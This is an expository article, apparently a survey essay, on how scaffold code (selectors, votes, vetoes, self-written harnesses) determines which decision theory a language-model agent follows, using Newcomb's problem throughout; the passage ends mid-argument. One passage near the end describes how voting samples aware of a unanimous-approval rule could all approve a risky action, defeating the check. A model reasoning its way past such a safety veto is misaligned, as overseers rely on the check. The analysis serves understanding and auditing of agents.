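# Decision rules in the code around a language model, and the decision theory of the whole system

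## Language models, the code around them and Newcomb's problem

A language-model agent combines a trained language model with ordinary program code to choose and carry out actions. The model may suggest actions or estimate how well each would turn out. The code around it often makes the final choice by counting votes, picking the highest score or searching through possible futures. Decision theory, a field that philosophy shares with economics and statistics, studies rules for choosing among actions whose results are uncertain. Its main schools recommend different actions in a small class of cases, of which Newcomb's problem is the best known. An agent that faces such a case will act as one school or another recommends, depending partly on the model's training and partly on hand-written code.

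### What a model does and what the code adds

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over possible outputs. A program then samples one output from that distribution. The model's weights, the learned numbers inside it, determine the distribution for any prompt, but not which output is sampled. If a model gives "take one box" a probability of 0.7 and "take both" a probability of 0.3, about three calls in ten will return "take both", so a single reply is weak evidence of which answer the model tends to give.

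A model on its own is also stateless, as *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) puts it, so nothing carries over from one call to the next unless a program puts it back into the prompt. The model also cannot act by itself, since the output "take one box" is just a string of characters until a program reads it and acts on it.

The scaffold is the program that calls the model, handles its outputs and carries out the actions, though usage of the term varies. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, uses it for any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "scaffold" and "agent harness" as synonyms. Some engineers use "scaffold" for what they assemble before a run and "harness" for the program that executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and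 Floridi, 2026) found no settled definition, and it dropped that distinction because in practice the running program keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents. Under all of these definitions, the model's weights are outside the scaffold.

The scaffold can change results a great deal. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of 50 programming tasks, the same model (Claude Opus 4.5) scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another, according to Gertler and colleagues. The comparison did not hold computing effort equal, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from design alone. It does show that the score reflects both the model and the scaffold, and Anthropic draws the same conclusion about testing agents in general. Likewise, in decision theory, the claim "This model takes one box" is incomplete without the prompts the model received and what the code did with its replies.

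### The propose, score, select loop

Many scaffolds that make choices share a common skeleton. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* divides each decision into a planning stage, which proposes candidate actions, evaluates them and selects one, and an execution stage, which carries out the selected action. A minimal version fits in eight lines:

```
1  function decide(situation, n):
2      candidates = n replies from model("Suggest one action.", situation)
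3      for each a in candidates:
4          reply = model("How good would this action be?", situation, a)
5          score[a] = read_number(reply)
6      choice = the candidate with the highest score
7      result = carry_out(choice)
8      return result, to go into the next situation
```

Only lines 2 and 4 call the weights. A programmer wrote the rest of the code and the two prompts, and chose the value of n. Line 2 is the proposer, lines 4 and 5 are the scorer, and line 6 is the selector. The selection rule is the procedure in line 6 that turns candidates and scores into one action. Taking the highest score is the most common rule and the easiest to read. The selector could instead pick at random with better odds for higher scores, take a majority vote, or reject every candidate and go back to line 2.

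Real agents often leave out stages. SayCan, a kitchen robot system from 2022, needs no proposer because its candidates are a fixed list of 551 skills, which the language model helps to score. In ReAct, also from 2022, the model reasons in text and then proposes a single action, which the code executes without scoring or selection. The eight-line skeleton therefore covers systems in which line 6 makes anything from most of the decision to none of it.

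Anyone who reads the code can see that line 6 takes a maximum, while the procedures for choosing that the weights also hold, learned in training, are hard to interpret. But line 6 does not show what its numbers measure. The question in line 4's prompt is how good an action "would be", and decision theorists have argued for half a century over how to understand that phrase.

### Expected utility, and what "if" means

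An outcome's utility is a number for how good it is, judged by the goals of whoever is choosing. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that it occurs if one takes the action.

The last clause matters, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he does not study. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. Suppose passing has a utility of 100 for him, an evening of study has a utility of −10, and his chance of passing is 80% with study and 30% without. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and not studying has 0.3 × 100 = 30.

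Nobody disputes how to read "if" in the student's case, but other cases are harder. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also be heads, even though the first toss doesn't influence the second. An action can likewise be evidence for something it doesn't cause, and the theories differ on whether such evidence should count.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts it. The rule is to choose the action a with the highest E[U | a], the expected utility conditional on a, where the chooser treats the action as one more piece of evidence about the world. (The quantity has no value for an action that the chooser is certain not to take, since one cannot condition on an event of probability zero.)

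Causal decision theory (CDT) says to choose the action with the highest E[U | do(a)], which counts only what the action causes. The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* gives the example of a gas grill, where the knob sets the gas, the gas sets the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. A cook who sees a low flame can normally infer that the knob is low. If something from outside forces the flame down while the knob is on high, the meat still comes out rare, but the low flame no longer carries any information about the knob. Mathematically, the intervention replaces the equation that normally determines the flame with a fixed value, which changes everything downstream of the flame accordingly and leaves everything upstream as it was. Writing do(a) treats the chooser's own action in the same way, as something set from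 outside that carries no information about its own causes.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. They keep the idea of an intervention, but an FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision procedure, wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure, rather than on one physical act. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. An FDT agent therefore cooperates with an exact psychological twin in a prisoner's dilemma, where a CDT agent would defect. Using FDT requires a map of everything that depends on the procedure's output, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no general method exists for drawing one.

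### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is correct for 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers has already forecast the choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left the box empty if it was two-boxing. The contents can no longer change. The chooser knows all of this except the forecast, and cares only about the money.

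| | Payoff from one-boxing | Payoff from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full (forecast: one-boxing) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty (forecast: two-boxing) | $0 | $1,000 |

Under EDT the probabilities depend on the choice. One-boxing is evidence, at 90%, that the opaque box is full, and two-boxing is evidence, at 90%, that it is empty:

- E[U | one box] = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
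- E[U | two boxes] = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT therefore recommends one box, by a wide margin.

Under CDT the choice cannot affect what the predictor has already done. Let p be the chooser's probability that the opaque box is full. It is the same number in both lines, because do(a) cuts the link between the choice and the forecast:

- E[U | do(one box)] = p × $1,000,000
- E[U | do(two boxes)] = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

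Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one for every value of p. Two-boxing pays more in each row of the table, so a chooser who follows CDT doesn't need to estimate p. Philosophers call this the dominance argument.

The evidential result does not depend on a remarkable predictor. Write r for the predictor's accuracy. EDT favours one box whenever

r × $1,000,000 > (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

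which simplifies to r > 0.5005. Anything above 50.05% will do, and a predictor only slightly better than a coin is enough to set the two theories at odds. At 60% the evidential figures are $600,000 and $401,000. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at that accuracy. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, doubts it, and thinks many people would still take one.

FDT gives the same two figures as EDT here, and so the same recommendation, as long as the predictor is right because it has modelled the chooser's decision procedure. Changing the procedure's output then changes both the forecast and the act. But a predictor could also reach 90% accuracy by knowing how people of a certain age and education tend to choose. The forecast would then only correlate with the choice, and FDT's definition gives no reason to count that correlation. So the stated accuracy is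 enough to work out what EDT recommends, but working out what FDT recommends also requires knowing how the predictor makes its forecasts.

The example can fail to separate EDT from CDT in two ways. First, the predictor's 90% accuracy may not hold for this chooser, given everything she knows. Neal discusses a published story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. EDT then recommends taking both boxes too. Second, the predictor may work by simulating the chooser's thoughts in full. A chooser who cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation has a causal reason to take one box, because her choice may determine whether the opaque box is filled. Neal argues that CDT recommends one-boxing in that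 case. This could happen with software, since running a copy of a program is the obvious way to predict it. The clear contrast between EDT's comparison of $900,000 with $101,000 and CDT's sure extra $1,000 therefore requires a predictor who studied the chooser beforehand and did not run a copy.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrational people. Some add that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, even though one-boxing itself is irrational. Neal sides with the two-boxers and grants that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, separates which decision theory an AI ought to follow from which one a given design does follow. An engineer can answer the second question without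 resolving the philosophical debate.

### Ordinary decisions and the question about the whole system

Most decisions are unlike Newcomb's problem. When everything that correlates with an action does so because the action causes it, E[U | a] and E[U | do(a)] are equal, and Yudkowsky and Soares show that the quantity FDT maximises equals them too. The student's decision is like this if studying correlates with passing only because it helps him pass. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argued that familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute between the causal and evidential theories, because the two give the same results in normal circumstances.

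A log of ten thousand sensible purchases or bug fixes cannot show which of the three theories a working agent follows if all three would have recommended every action. To identify the theory, we need either to observe cases in which an action is evidence of something it does not cause, or to examine how the agent computes its choices. Oesterheld thinks the differences between the theories are "probably inconsequential in most situations", but he notes that AI could expose them more often, because software exists in many copies and other programs can run it to predict its behavior.

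In Newcomb's problem, the eight-line loop has two candidates, taking one box and taking both. If the model in line 4 returns 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two, line 6 takes the higher number and the system one-boxes. If the model instead treats the contents as already settled and gives the opaque box an even chance of being full, it returns 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two. The system then two-boxes, although the code is unchanged.

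The scorer's decision theory may not always be the one the whole system follows. Oesterheld examines an agent that picks actions to maximise the score it will receive from an overseer, which bases the score on expected utility. Each can follow EDT or CDT. The overseer may compute E[U | a] or E[U | do(a)], and the agent may treat its own action as evidence about the coming score or only as a cause of it. The boundaries of the system are also open to argument. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* asks whether a proposing prompt and an evaluating prompt make up one agent or two simpler ones working together. Which decision theory, then, does the whole system follow when code picks and a model evaluates?

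## Finding which part of the system makes the choice

The decision theory of the whole system depends on where the system makes its choice, so the first step is to read the program and follow one decision through it. *From Prompt to Harness* (Li, 2026) traces a small programming agent this way. The code assembles the context, the model replies, an action runs, and the result goes into the next prompt. The reader can then mark the proposer, the scorer, the selector and any veto, which is a check that can reject an action before it runs.

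Most of a scaffold plays none of these roles. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) lists what scaffolds typically manage, including tools, prompts, memory, calls to other models, self-critique, and procedures such as majority voting. Tools and memory affect what the model can do and what it sees, but they don't choose between actions. Voting does, and a call to another model may. It helps to check how many candidate actions the program holds at each line that triggers an action. If it holds only one and cannot reject it, the code makes no choice there.

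A commenter on *Scaffolded LLMs*, a 2023 forum post, thought the word "scaffold" put the emphasis on the wrong part of the system. In the commenter's view, the program describes what the whole system does, and the model calls are only subroutines that supply some of the reasoning steps. This description fits only some agents well.

### Three ways to divide the work

It fits worst where the code only carries out what the model replies:

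```
1  repeat:
2      reply = model(situation)
3      if reply is "done": stop
4      result = carry_out(reply)
5      add reply and result to situation
```

Many coding agents run on a loop like this. The starting agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files, and the model decides at each step which to use. Given Newcomb's problem, such a program opens whichever boxes the model's reply names, so the whole system follows whatever decision theory the model follows under that prompt.

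The programmer sets the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is and can act as a selection rule. At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). If the answer is a single token, a model that gives one-boxing a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1 will one-box every time at temperature 0.

In a second arrangement, the code picks among candidates that a model has produced. The eight-line loop works this way, and so does the Self-Taught Optimizer. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Self-Taught Optimizer prompts a language model for several improved versions of a program and keeps the one that scores highest on a given utility function.

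The language model may make the choice even when the program contains a list of candidates. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing design in which code generates the legal moves and the language model ranks them, so the model makes the choice.

Code can also limit what the model may decide. In the version of AutoHarness that Lou and colleagues tested most, the model proposes a move and a function checks whether it is legal. If the move is illegal, the code prompts the model again with a warning. If a system has only two possible actions, rejecting one amounts to choosing the other. For example, in a choice between taking one box and taking both, a check that rejected "take both boxes" would make any such system a one-boxer, or make it loop forever if the model never proposed anything else.

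### EvoBelief, where code limits the model

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, give code much more authority. Their agent works in text-based household tasks, grid puzzles and simulated laboratories, and it learns rules about how each environment responds to actions. The weights never change. A single decision goes through five steps:

1. The language model, prompted as an actor, drafts an action.
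2. Code or a further model call adds alternatives to the draft.
3. The same model, prompted as a predictor, forecasts the outcome of each candidate. Its prompt tells it not to "propose, edit, select, authorize, or recommend an action".
4. Code checks which learned rules apply to each candidate and revises the forecasts accordingly.
5. Code selects by fixed priorities. It may return a candidate, the first step of a plan built from the rules, or a step in an experiment.

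After an action, the model may report whether the forecast came true, but code also determines whether the result counts as evidence about any rule. In environments where the agent attempts many tasks, a rule can influence actions only after it has held in at least two episodes and for at least two different sets of objects. Counterexamples can remove that influence. The actor never receives the rules, and when code replaces its draft, its next prompt contains no notice of the change.

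In one household task, the agent was standing across the kitchen from the fridge when it had to cool a mug. A control version, with the same actor and predictor but no learned rules, predicted that cooling would work, tried it from where it stood, and never finished the task. EvoBelief had a rule that cooling requires standing at the open fridge, so code overrode the draft action and sent the agent to the fridge first. The agent finished in ten decisions.

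Wang and colleagues count how often this happens on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks. They ran two models, each with and without a memory of earlier tasks. In each of the four settings, the action differed from the draft in 237 to 324 of the decisions that a learned rule licensed, for a total of 1,115 out of 3,023 (37%). Of all the actions taken by Claude Haiku 4.5 with memory, rules changed 250 out of 3,086, or about 8%. A few overrides can still matter a lot. Without memory, Haiku solved 66% of tasks in EvoBelief and 43% in the control version.

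Code makes the final choice in this system, but it contains neither E[U | a] nor E[U | do(a)]. The predictor returns a description of the outcome and labels such as "feasible" or "blocked", and the selector applies priorities to them. If no learned rule applies, the system makes the choice it would have made without rules. An agent that faced Newcomb's problem only once would have had no chance to validate a rule about it, so the draft and the forecasts, which both come from the model's weights, would determine its choice.

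The same four questions sort all of these designs:

| System | Proposes | Scores | Selects | Can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tool-use loop | Model | Nothing | Model | Nothing |
| Eight-line loop | Model | Model | Code | Nothing |
| Lou and colleagues, ranking version | Code | Model | Model | Nothing |
| Lou and colleagues, checking version | Model | Nothing | Model | Code |
| Wang and colleagues | Model, often with code | Model, revised by code | Code | Code |

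### When the proposer leaves nothing to select

A selector can only choose from what it receives. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that always prefers two boxes, and the code draws five candidates from a model that proposes two-boxing in 5% of samples. The chance that all five candidates are one-boxing is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. The rule gets to pick two boxes only in the remaining 22.6% of runs. In general, if the model proposes an action with probability q and the code draws n independent candidates, the action is available with probability

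1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 5%, the code needs 14 candidates for two-boxing to be among them in more than half of runs, and 45 candidates for 90% of runs.

The opposite rule, which always prefers one box, leads to two-boxing only if all five candidates are two-boxing, which happens about once in three million runs. So two programs with opposite selection rules both one-box most of the time, because the model usually proposes one-boxing. The calculation assumes separate samples at a temperature above 0. At temperature 0 the five calls should all return the same answer, so the selection rule would make no difference.

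Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) argues in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that picking the best of several agents' answers reaches the best single agent's quality ceiling sooner but doesn't raise it.

If a log keeps only the final action, the system with the two-boxing rule looks like a one-boxer that sometimes makes mistakes. The log should therefore keep every candidate and its score. The number to compute is the share of decisions in which the selector received at least two different actions. This requires counting "take both" and "open the two boxes" as the same action, since the selector can't change the action if the candidates differ only in wording. It also helps to record how often the selected action differs from the model's first draft, as Wang and colleagues do after standardizing the wording.

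One fix is to give the selection rule a fixed list of actions. On ALFWorld and in its grid puzzles, EvoBelief's code builds the alternatives from the environment's published list of action types and the objects seen so far. For Newcomb's problem, the list has two entries, and the selection rule then operates in every run. A fixed list won't work when there are too many possible actions to list, as when an agent writes software.

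Another fix is to require the candidates to differ. In the simulated laboratories, EvoBelief makes a separate model call for alternatives, with a prompt that allows only actions different from the draft. But the prompt also allows an empty list, so the code still has to check that it received a real alternative. EvoBelief's planner is a further safeguard because the first step of a plan can be an action that no model call proposed.

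### How much scaffolds change results

Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of scaffolds on a larger scale than the SWE-Bench Mobile comparison. Gundlach and colleagues used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports the accuracy and cost of 18 models on benchmarks in programming, web browsing and scientific work. The leaderboard typically runs each model in both a general-purpose scaffold and one made for the benchmark. After accounting for cost and differences between benchmarks, they found that the scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the model did. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

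Scaffolds also changed which models scored higher. On GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as web research and reading files, a pair of models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order when the scaffold changed, compared with 50% by chance. The comparisons use existing leaderboard data, in which most scaffolds appear on a single benchmark, and the data aren't enough to identify which component of a scaffold made the difference.

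Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a controlled experiment with five models, three scaffolds and 139 questions, planning three attempts at each. The scaffolds were ReAct, which is a plain loop of reasoning and acting, one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that wrote a plan and then executed it. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, excluding runs affected by a fault in the provider's software. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap from 28 points to 14.

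The ReAct agent also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so the gap reflects both the loop and the tools. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did clearly worse on the easier questions with the one that made it plan first, scoring 23%. A scaffold's structure can therefore affect scores even when the tools don't change. On the harder questions, Opus gained the most of the three Anthropic models, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

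These studies measure task success, and GAIA's questions, like most ordinary decisions, don't distinguish between decision theories. The 28-point gap also didn't require a hand-written rule for comparing scored actions, because the language model does the rating in the better scaffold. A large effect on accuracy therefore doesn't show that code makes the choice. Conversely, a one-line change to a selector could switch a system from one-boxing to two-boxing without changing its GAIA score.

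### Search inside the weights

A system can search and select even if the code around the model has no selection step, provided the model's weights encode that behavior after training. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can happen in a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Their agent explores a hidden branching tree in which one endpoint is the goal. At each step it sees only where it is and whether that place is a fork, a dead end or the goal. It can go down a branch or back up, and is rewarded only for reaching the goal.

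When trained by reinforcement learning on that reward alone, the network develops a depth-first search, in which it follows a branch to the end, backs up from a dead end, and tries the next branch. Two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that retrieve information from earlier in its input, together carry out this search. One head lowers the score of every branch already tried at the current fork. The other raises the score of going back at a dead end and lowers it at a fork. Once the agent has tried every branch at a fork, their scores are all lower than the score of going back, so the agent goes back.

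When the network was trained only on trees one level deep, its success rate fell exponentially with depth on deeper trees. After further training on two-level trees, it could search deeper ones as well. When some branches were more likely to hold the goal and the training favoured early rewards, the network learned to try the most likely branches first. The program does not contain this probability-based selection rule. It only samples a move and carries it out.

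The network is far simpler than a language model, and the proof relies on a simplified architecture and a staged training schedule. The result shows that search can arise this way, but not how often it does in commercial models. Someone reading a plain tool-use loop can conclude only that the code doesn't select. To find out what rule the weights follow, one has to study the language model's behaviour, for instance by replacing one part of the system and seeing what changes, or examine its internals.

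Developers can also train a model inside a particular scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues note that Anthropic can train Claude within its own coding scaffold, Claude Code, and speculate that the two may improve together. A model trained that way might learn some of the procedure its scaffold used to supply.

### Scaffolds that a model wrote

Models as well as people now write scaffolds. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that revises its own scaffold while its weights stay fixed. The scaffold is an ordinary collection of source files, so people can inspect each revision before it runs, and they can read a selection rule written by a model as easily as one written by a programmer.

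The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how such revisions can move the choice to a different part of the system. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, it began with the plain tool-use loop and rewrote its own program over 80 rounds, raising its score on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, from 20% to 50%. One step it added, which no person had written, makes several attempts at a task and has another model evaluate them and select the best. People wrote the outer process that picks which agents to revise in each round, and the agent could not modify it. That process favours agents that score well and have few descendants.

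*Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) also starts from a plain loop. Its model-written scaffolds may intervene at any step and even replace the solution that the agent submits. In such a system, model-written code could carry out a different action from the one the weights generated.

Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete game-playing programs for 16 single-player games. The programs choose every move without calling a model. Their average reward was 0.870, against 0.844 for the much larger GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The researchers wrote the procedure that searched for better programs and the formula that scored them, which gives zero for an illegal move and otherwise rises with the reward from the game.

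When a system can edit its own scaffold, the term "hand-written" is best kept for the code that people wrote and the system cannot change. That part can be small. The system in *SIA* (2026) updates both its scaffold and its weights, and the paper also describes Hyperagents, a system that can edit even its rules for editing the scaffold. A line of code that picks the highest-scoring option does the same thing whoever wrote it. But if the system can change its own code, any claim about its decision theory applies only to the version that someone examined. Bobadilla-Suarez argues that audits should track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model, because frozen weights don't guarantee steady behaviour.

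Knowing who or what wrote a rule helps in guessing its purpose. A programmer who writes a selector may intend it to follow CDT or EDT, and may say so in a comment. The Darwin Gödel Machine's outer process selects for scaffolds that solve more programming tasks. The theories agree on nearly all such tasks, so there is little reason to expect the winning scaffold to follow one theory rather than another.

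## Majority vote and best-of-n selection

An engineer who has found the selector still has to work out what its rule favours. Two rules are very common. A majority vote samples several answers from the model and returns the most frequent one. Best-of-n samples n answers, scores each and returns the highest-scoring one. Neither rule is defined in terms of causes or evidence, but both affect how often the system acts on the model's leaning.

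### What a vote maximises

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting for language models in 2022, under the name self-consistency. The code sends the model the same question many times at a temperature above 0, discards the reasoning in each reply and counts the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

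Voting works well on such problems partly because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. As *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out, an answer that appears in only 20% of samples can still win if the other 80% are all different. When there are only two options, the winner needs more than half of the samples, because the rest all give the other answer.

A majority vote estimates the model's most probable answer, because each answer's share of the vote approaches the probability the model gives it as the number of samples grows. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses this fact to prove that a large enough vote almost always returns the more probable of two answers, whether or not that answer is correct.

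That answer is the best choice if every correct answer gains the same amount g and every error costs the same amount l. If P(a) is the probability that answer a is correct, its expected value is

P(a) × g − (1 − P(a)) × l = P(a) × (g + l) − l,

which rises with P(a). If the stakes differ between answers, the most probable one can be a poor choice.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding allows for different stakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) derives it from the principle of maximising expected utility. The code picks the candidate a with the highest average gain over m samples:

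(1/m) × [G(a, y₁) + G(a, y₂) + … + G(a, yₘ)],

where G(a, y) is the gain from choosing a if sample y is correct. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, showed that self-consistency is a special case. If G is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the sum just counts votes.

Suppose five samples estimate that a repair will take 10, 10, 19, 20 and 21 days. A vote returns 10. If the loss is the number of days by which an estimate is off, minimum Bayes risk returns 19, because its errors across the five samples total 21 days, compared with 30 for the estimate of 10. The programmer has to choose G, and any faults in G carry over to the method. Bertsch and colleagues note that when G is BLEU, a standard score for translations, the method is biased toward shorter sentences.

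### When the most common answer leads to the wrong action

A medical example shows how much a majority vote and an expected-value calculation can differ. A model reads a patient's record many times and names condition 1 in 60% of its samples and condition 2 in the other 40%. Treating for condition 1 gains 10 if the patient has it and loses 100 if the patient has condition 2, while waiting gives 0 in both cases.

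Code that takes the most common diagnosis and treats for it will treat this patient. If the sample shares are good estimates of the probabilities, the expected value of treating is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34,

so code that maximises expected value waits. Minimum Bayes risk gives the same result when the candidates are the two actions and the samples are the diagnoses. Bertsch and colleagues call these the hypothesis set and the evidence set, and the two need not be the same.

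Treating is worthwhile only when condition 1 is at least 90.9% likely. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the general threshold as the loss from acting wrongly divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly holding back. Here the threshold is 100 / (100 + 10).

The programmer could instead ask the model in each sample whether to treat or wait, and count those answers. The model then has to weigh the costs itself. If it weighs them correctly, it will nearly always answer "wait", and that will be the result of the vote. But Yamin and colleagues found that small models, with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters, often chose actions that contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. The models also changed their probabilities when the prompt included payoffs. If most samples make such a mistake, a majority vote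 will produce it more consistently than a single sample would. Self-consistency also did poorly as a baseline for the expected-utility system in *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024).

Another possible repair is to treat only if 91% of the samples name condition 1. This works only if the share of samples that agree is a good estimate of the chance that they are right. Bahuguna (2026) tested this in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, using two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's most common answer was right less often on these questions than on those where its samples agreed least.

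Minimum Bayes risk can also bring in a decision theory, which a plain count lacks. Suppose the code samples the model many times on whether the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is full, and 70% of the samples are "yes". If the code uses that 70% for both actions, one-boxing has an expected value of $700,000 and two-boxing $701,000. This is the causal calculation again, because the probability doesn't depend on the action. An evidential comparison would need a separate set of samples for each action, with a prompt that treats the action as evidence about the forecast.

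### A vote strengthens the model's leaning

If the samples answer "one box" or "two boxes" directly, the code counts them without any reference to payoffs, causes or evidence. One could swap the two labels and the code would work in the same way. It adds no theory of its own, but it does make the more common answer more common still. If each sample one-boxes with probability p, independently of the others, an odd number n of votes gives a one-boxing majority with probability

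Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n.

| Chance that one sample one-boxes | 5 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 55% | 59% | 69% | 84% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |

When the code takes a majority vote over 25 samples, a model that one-boxes in 60% of samples produces a system that one-boxes in about 85% of runs. If the model's rate is 40%, the system one-boxes in about 15% of runs. A small prompt change that moves the model across 50% can therefore reverse the system's usual choice.

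Bahuguna measured this effect on questions with known answers. A vote over 64 samples lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions improved a lot. The drops on individual questions contradict the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that accuracy always improves with more samples.

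*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that judged whether programming agents had met set criteria. On the one-fifth of criteria that a single call usually got wrong, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and 0% with nine. The 0% is true by construction, because the researchers identified those criteria from the same nine calls. The formula predicts the decline leading up to it.

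The way the code groups answers can matter as much as the number of votes. Suppose 40% of samples answer "one box", 35% answer "take both" and 25% answer "open the two boxes". Code that compares exact wording returns "one box", although 60% of the samples favour two boxes, so the programmer's choice of comparison accidentally reverses the model's leaning.

Voting also makes the system easier to predict. Suppose a predictor faces many systems, half of which one-box in 60% of samples and half of which two-box in 60%. The predictor knows which way each system leans but not how its random samples will turn out. If each system acts on a single sample, the predictor is right for 60% of one-boxers and 60% of two-boxers. If each system takes a majority vote over 25 samples, the predictor's accuracy rises to 85% for both groups, and with 41 samples it reaches the 90% of the running example. The extra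 votes strengthen the correlation between action and forecast, which matters to an evidential chooser, without changing the weights.

Voting has different effects if developers use the votes to train the model. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson (2026) studied reinforcement learning that treats the majority answer as correct. This often recovers most of the gain from training on verified answers, even though many of the votes are wrong. Wilson argues that this happens because errors on different questions push the weights in unrelated directions and cancel out. A leaning towards one decision theory might not cancel, because it could push the weights in the same direction on every Newcomb-like question. Wilson did not test such questions.

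### Samples that know they are voting

A scaffold normally uses the same prompt for every sample and doesn't mention a vote. Telling the model that its reply is one of 25 votes changes the decision it makes in each sample, because it is then choosing a vote that may not affect the result.

Economists have studied this situation in juries. A vote is pivotal if it decides the outcome, which under majority rule happens when the other votes are evenly split. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (2025) proves that a voter's strategy affects her expected utility only through the cases where she is pivotal. A careful juror should therefore ask what would probably be true if her vote were pivotal. The answer can lead her to vote against her own evidence, a result that *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) credits to Austen-Smith and Banks (1996).

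The effect can be strong when conviction requires a unanimous vote. A juror is then pivotal only if everyone else has voted to convict, and their votes may outweigh her own doubts. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) attributes this insight to Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998).

A scaffold could have the same problem if it carries out a risky action only when all 25 samples approve. A sample that takes this rule into account can reason that its approval matters only if the other 24 approve, in which case the action is probably safe. If every sample reasons this way, they all approve and the check fails. The analogy is limited because each juror in these models has private evidence, while samples from one model share a prompt and weights and differ only through random sampling. The other samples' votes therefore provide less information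 about the world.

In Newcomb's problem, the effect of the notice depends on how the model reasons:

- A sample that reasons causally takes the other 24 votes as given. If each one-boxes with probability 0.6, they split evenly about 10% of the time. Breaking the tie in favour of two boxes then gains $1,000, for an expected gain of about $100, and in all other cases the vote changes nothing. The sample votes for two boxes.
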